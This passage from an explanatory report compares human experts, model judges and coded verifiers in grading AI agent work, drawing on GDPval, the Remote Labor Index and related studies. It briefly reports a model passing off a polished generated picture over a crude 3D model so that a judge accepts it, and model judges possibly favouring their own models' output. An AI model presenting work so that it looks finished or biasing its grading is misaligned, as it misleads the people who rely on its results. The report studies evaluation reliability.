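| Rosset and colleagues: Universal Verifier and people | 106 | 88% | 0.58 |
| Dong and colleagues: a model and a group of people | 104 | 76–82% | 0.19–0.32 |

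Raw agreement varies much less than kappa, partly because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when nearly every run has the same result. Suppose a grader accepts 5% of failures and rejects 10% of successes. If half of the runs succeed, it agrees with an infallible grader 92.5% of the time, and kappa is 0.85. If only 5% succeed, raw agreement rises to 94.8% but kappa falls to 0.61, even though the grader's error rates are the same.

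The Browserbase annotators' results show the same effect. After reading the verifier's reasons, they disagreed with each other on 18 runs instead of 22, yet kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The published figures imply that the share of success verdicts fell from about 40% to about 25%, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

A poor grader can also have high raw agreement with human reviewers. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong numbers. A simple program then searched each trajectory for signs that the agent had checked a result. The program agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs, or 83%. But the reviewer found a genuine check in only six runs, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed on 75. Kappa was 0.29, mainly because the program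 counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop.

The question was hard for people too. Two annotators who had not seen the program's labels also had a kappa of only 0.29 with each other. The program and the annotators agreed in every run on whether the final answer was correct. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, but deciding whether an agent "checked" something requires interpreting its behaviour. The same difference appears in the web audits, where the two models used by Dong and colleagues had a kappa of 0.71 on whether a recorded failure was genuine and 0.41 on why the agent had failed.

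Even within one benchmark, the better grader depends on the task. In MiniWeb, the model judge was slightly more accurate overall than the coded verifiers. But for dragging sliders and similar gestures, the verifiers agreed with the person 98% of the time, while the judge did so 92% of the time. The server's log contains a slider's exact value, which may be hard to read from a screenshot.

Agreement in AgencyBench was probably high largely because the experts and the model judges scored the work against the same written criteria and did not have to decide for themselves what makes a good board game. The result shows that the judges apply those criteria much as the experts do. If the criteria omitted something players care about, both groups would overlook it and kappa would not change.

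The instructions given to people also affect which errors they find. In MiniWeb, the person checked the same required steps as the software and confirmed all 30 sampled runs that both graders had passed. METR asked maintainers the broader question of whether they would accept each patch into their project, and they rejected more than half of the patches that had passed the tests.

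## Work products graded by professionals: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

METR's maintainers reviewed patches that a project's tests had already graded. Much professional work has no such tests, because code cannot determine whether a legal memo is persuasive or an advertisement looks amateurish. Two evaluations from October 2025, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, therefore use human graders for every result. In both, an agent receives a brief and some files, and graders compare its work with a professional's work from the same brief.

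### GDPval: which version is better?

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations with high total pay, including lawyers, nurses and journalists. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks that take a person about seven hours on average. The published scores come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI released. In one of these, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, the agent draws a stage plot, a diagram that shows a venue's crew where a band's musicians and equipment go.

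An expert in the same occupation sees the brief and ranks two or more unlabelled versions of the work. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the professional's version. The experts could sometimes guess which version came from a model. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with the experts rating 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% and GPT-4o 12.5%, though these two figures may leave out ties. GDPval's leaderboard reports wins with and without ties separately, according to Epoch AI.

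Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Other experts re-rated work by GPT-5 that had lost to the professional's. They judged about 29% of it unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, and preferred 23% of it to the professional's version. The rest, nearly half, was usable but weaker. If graders had judged only whether the work was usable, GPT-5 would have passed roughly 80% of the time.

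To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value of 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

On average, two experts agreed 71% of the time. An experimental automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. A coin flip would reach 50% on this measure, so the experts exceeded chance by 21 percentage points and the automatic grader by 16. The automatic grader also agreed less with experts about the work of strong OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. OpenAI recommends human experts for grading and does not consider the automatic grader a full substitute.

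### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers larger projects than GDPval. Researchers from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects, mostly past jobs bought from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The projects include 3D modelling, architecture, video and audio work. They took the professionals an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633.

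In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. An evaluator looks at the brief, the freelancer's ring and the agent's ring, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The agent's version must also meet the brief as well as the freelancer's does. If the freelancer's ring has a minor flaw, the evaluator should forgive a similar flaw in the agent's. Three evaluators vote, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which a majority accepts the agent's work. Unlike GDPval's experts, these evaluators know which version a human made.

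The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because they rejected almost everything. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time. In a better check, two of the researchers re-examined work from 50 random projects and found no wrongly rejected deliverables. With a sample of 50, up to 5.8% of the rejections could still be wrong, which would more than triple a score of 2.5%. The researchers rechecked every accepted deliverable, so any remaining errors probably made scores too low.

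The choice of projects also lowered scores. The researchers left out content writing because models could already do many of those projects, so the automation rate is not an estimate of how much freelance work agents can do.

When the Remote Labor Index launched, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 had 1.7%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates this update to July 2026 and gives the best result as 16.1%. The 16.1% is an earlier figure that covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

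Better harnesses probably account for some of the increase. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised their drafts. The spending limit per project also rose from $30 to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

### What people notice

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Code could have caught some of the problems the evaluators found, such as corrupted files or a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. It would be much harder to write a verifier that rejects childlike drawings, or a house whose appearance changes from one picture to the next.

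GDPval's experts also reward presentation. GPT-5 was especially accurate but lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude Opus 4.1 did best on layout and appearance. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before finishing. This removed the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs. Together with other instructions in the same prompt, it also raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. A verifier that checked only the numbers in those PDFs would not have detected the improvement.

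Human graders can also recognise a sensible interpretation of an unclear brief, even one that nobody anticipated. GDPval makes little use of this advantage, since experts rated 89% of its tasks as well specified. In a separate test, GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the briefs to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that agents could take over whole professions.

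### What the verdicts cost

An expert's first review of a GDPval task took 109 minutes on average, which costs about $86 at median wages. At that rate, grading one model with nine comparisons for each of the 220 tasks would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. The true cost was probably lower, since experts can work faster on tasks they already know.

For the Remote Labor Index, evaluating one project took 11.4 minutes, which adds up to about 140 hours per model if three people judge every project. Evaluations were quick because most of the work had obvious flaws and evaluators could stop at the first fatal one. Mazeika and colleagues expect reviews to take longer, and evaluators to agree less often, as agents improve. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* acknowledges that the expense already makes it hard to test new agents often.

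Expert verdicts are also hard to repeat, because a new panel may judge the same files differently. In GDPval, three experts graded each attempt, so individual disagreements partly average out. But hiring more experts would not help OpenAI remove a bias that most of them share, such as favoring attractive slides.

Anyone who uses an agent for such work also has to pay for the review. Suppose a professional lets a model try a task once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if it is not good enough. The expected time is

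M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, w the model's win rate and H the time the professional would need alone. For GPT-5, this is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, compared with 404 without the model. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as a professional, but the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won less often, it was slower than working alone.

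### When models replace the experts

GDPval-AA, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses GDPval's 220 public tasks but replaces the experts with model judges. The judges compare two models' work on the same task, and each model's wins and losses determine its Elo rating, a score also used in chess. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the first version had a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and Artificial Analysis tested whether it favored its own work. A second version followed on June 15, 2026. Version 2.1 uses a panel of judges and one attempt per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

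Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 2.1 with a rating of 1866, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a fixed rating of 1600. On the usual Elo scale, a 266-point lead means that the judges would prefer Opus's work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. Because the comparison no longer includes the professional's version, the ratings rank models but cannot show whether any model's work is as good as a professional's, which was GDPval's original question.

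The Center for AI Safety tested whether a model judge could answer its acceptance question. The judge was an agent that opened the work in real applications. The researchers adjusted its threshold until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, close to the human rate of 3.3%. They then applied it to two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
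| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Human graders rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 outputs that the judge accepted. The judge accepted at most about 3% of failures (the rate called a earlier) for the older models but at least 12% for GPT-5.5, so correcting GPT-5.5's score with the older models' error rate would have left it far too high. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90.

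One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how better models can fool a judge. The project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To discover this, a judge has to open the file in 3D software and inspect it, and that kind of computer work is difficult for agents.

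### Research judged by the people who had done it

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports expert grades for whole research papers written by an agent. Claude Opus 4.8 received the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

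A verifier that checked only the engineering would have rated the work much higher. The agent ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and supplied code to reproduce its results, but it was weak at drawing conclusions. On the question of how to detect when the data given to a model differs from its training data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this "a huge leap".

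The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the questions, so they may have been harsher than other experts. Blind peer review avoids this problem but is also unreliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the first model or harness caused them.

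The agents also had AI reviewers. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft, which matches the experts' verdicts, but a reviewer that rejects every paper would have matched them equally well. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its praise too much weight.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that are hard to score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the best public models already have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable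 answers.

### Why the scores differ

It is tempting to treat the gap between human-graded and automatically graded scores as a measure of how much automatic graders exaggerate. The following scores for the same models come from about the same months, autumn 2025 for the first two rows and mid-2026 for the others:

| Model | GDPval (experts) | Remote Labor Index (evaluators) | SWE-bench Pro (tests) |
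|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% | 25.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | – | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 6.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 8.3% | 69.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 15.8% | 80.3% |

GPT-5's two human-graded scores are 37 points apart, and its score from automatic tests lies between them, so human grading alone does not explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index.

The rankings agree only partly. The three newer models are in the same order on the Remote Labor Index and SWE-bench Pro, but only five projects separate GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on the Remote Labor Index. On Harbor-Index, which mostly uses coded verifiers, GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than Opus 4.8. Among the older models, GPT-5 did better than Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Pro, but GDPval's experts preferred Opus 4.1's work.

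These gaps are partly due to differences in the tasks, since a model can be good at repairing code and bad at animation. The standards of success also differ. A patch has to pass tests, a freelance project has to satisfy a client, and a GDPval deliverable has to match or beat a professional's. GPT-5's win rate on GDPval is 39%, but an estimated 80% of the same deliverables are usable.

The remaining cause is grading error, and we can't measure its size by comparing scores from different benchmarks. It can be isolated only by having two graders assess the same runs by the same standard. The studies of patches and web tasks compared grades for the same runs, but METR's maintainers and the projects' tests applied different standards. The Center for AI Safety's judge and human evaluators both decided whether a client would accept the work, so the difference of nearly 12 points in their verdicts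 on GPT-5.5 is much better evidence of grading error.
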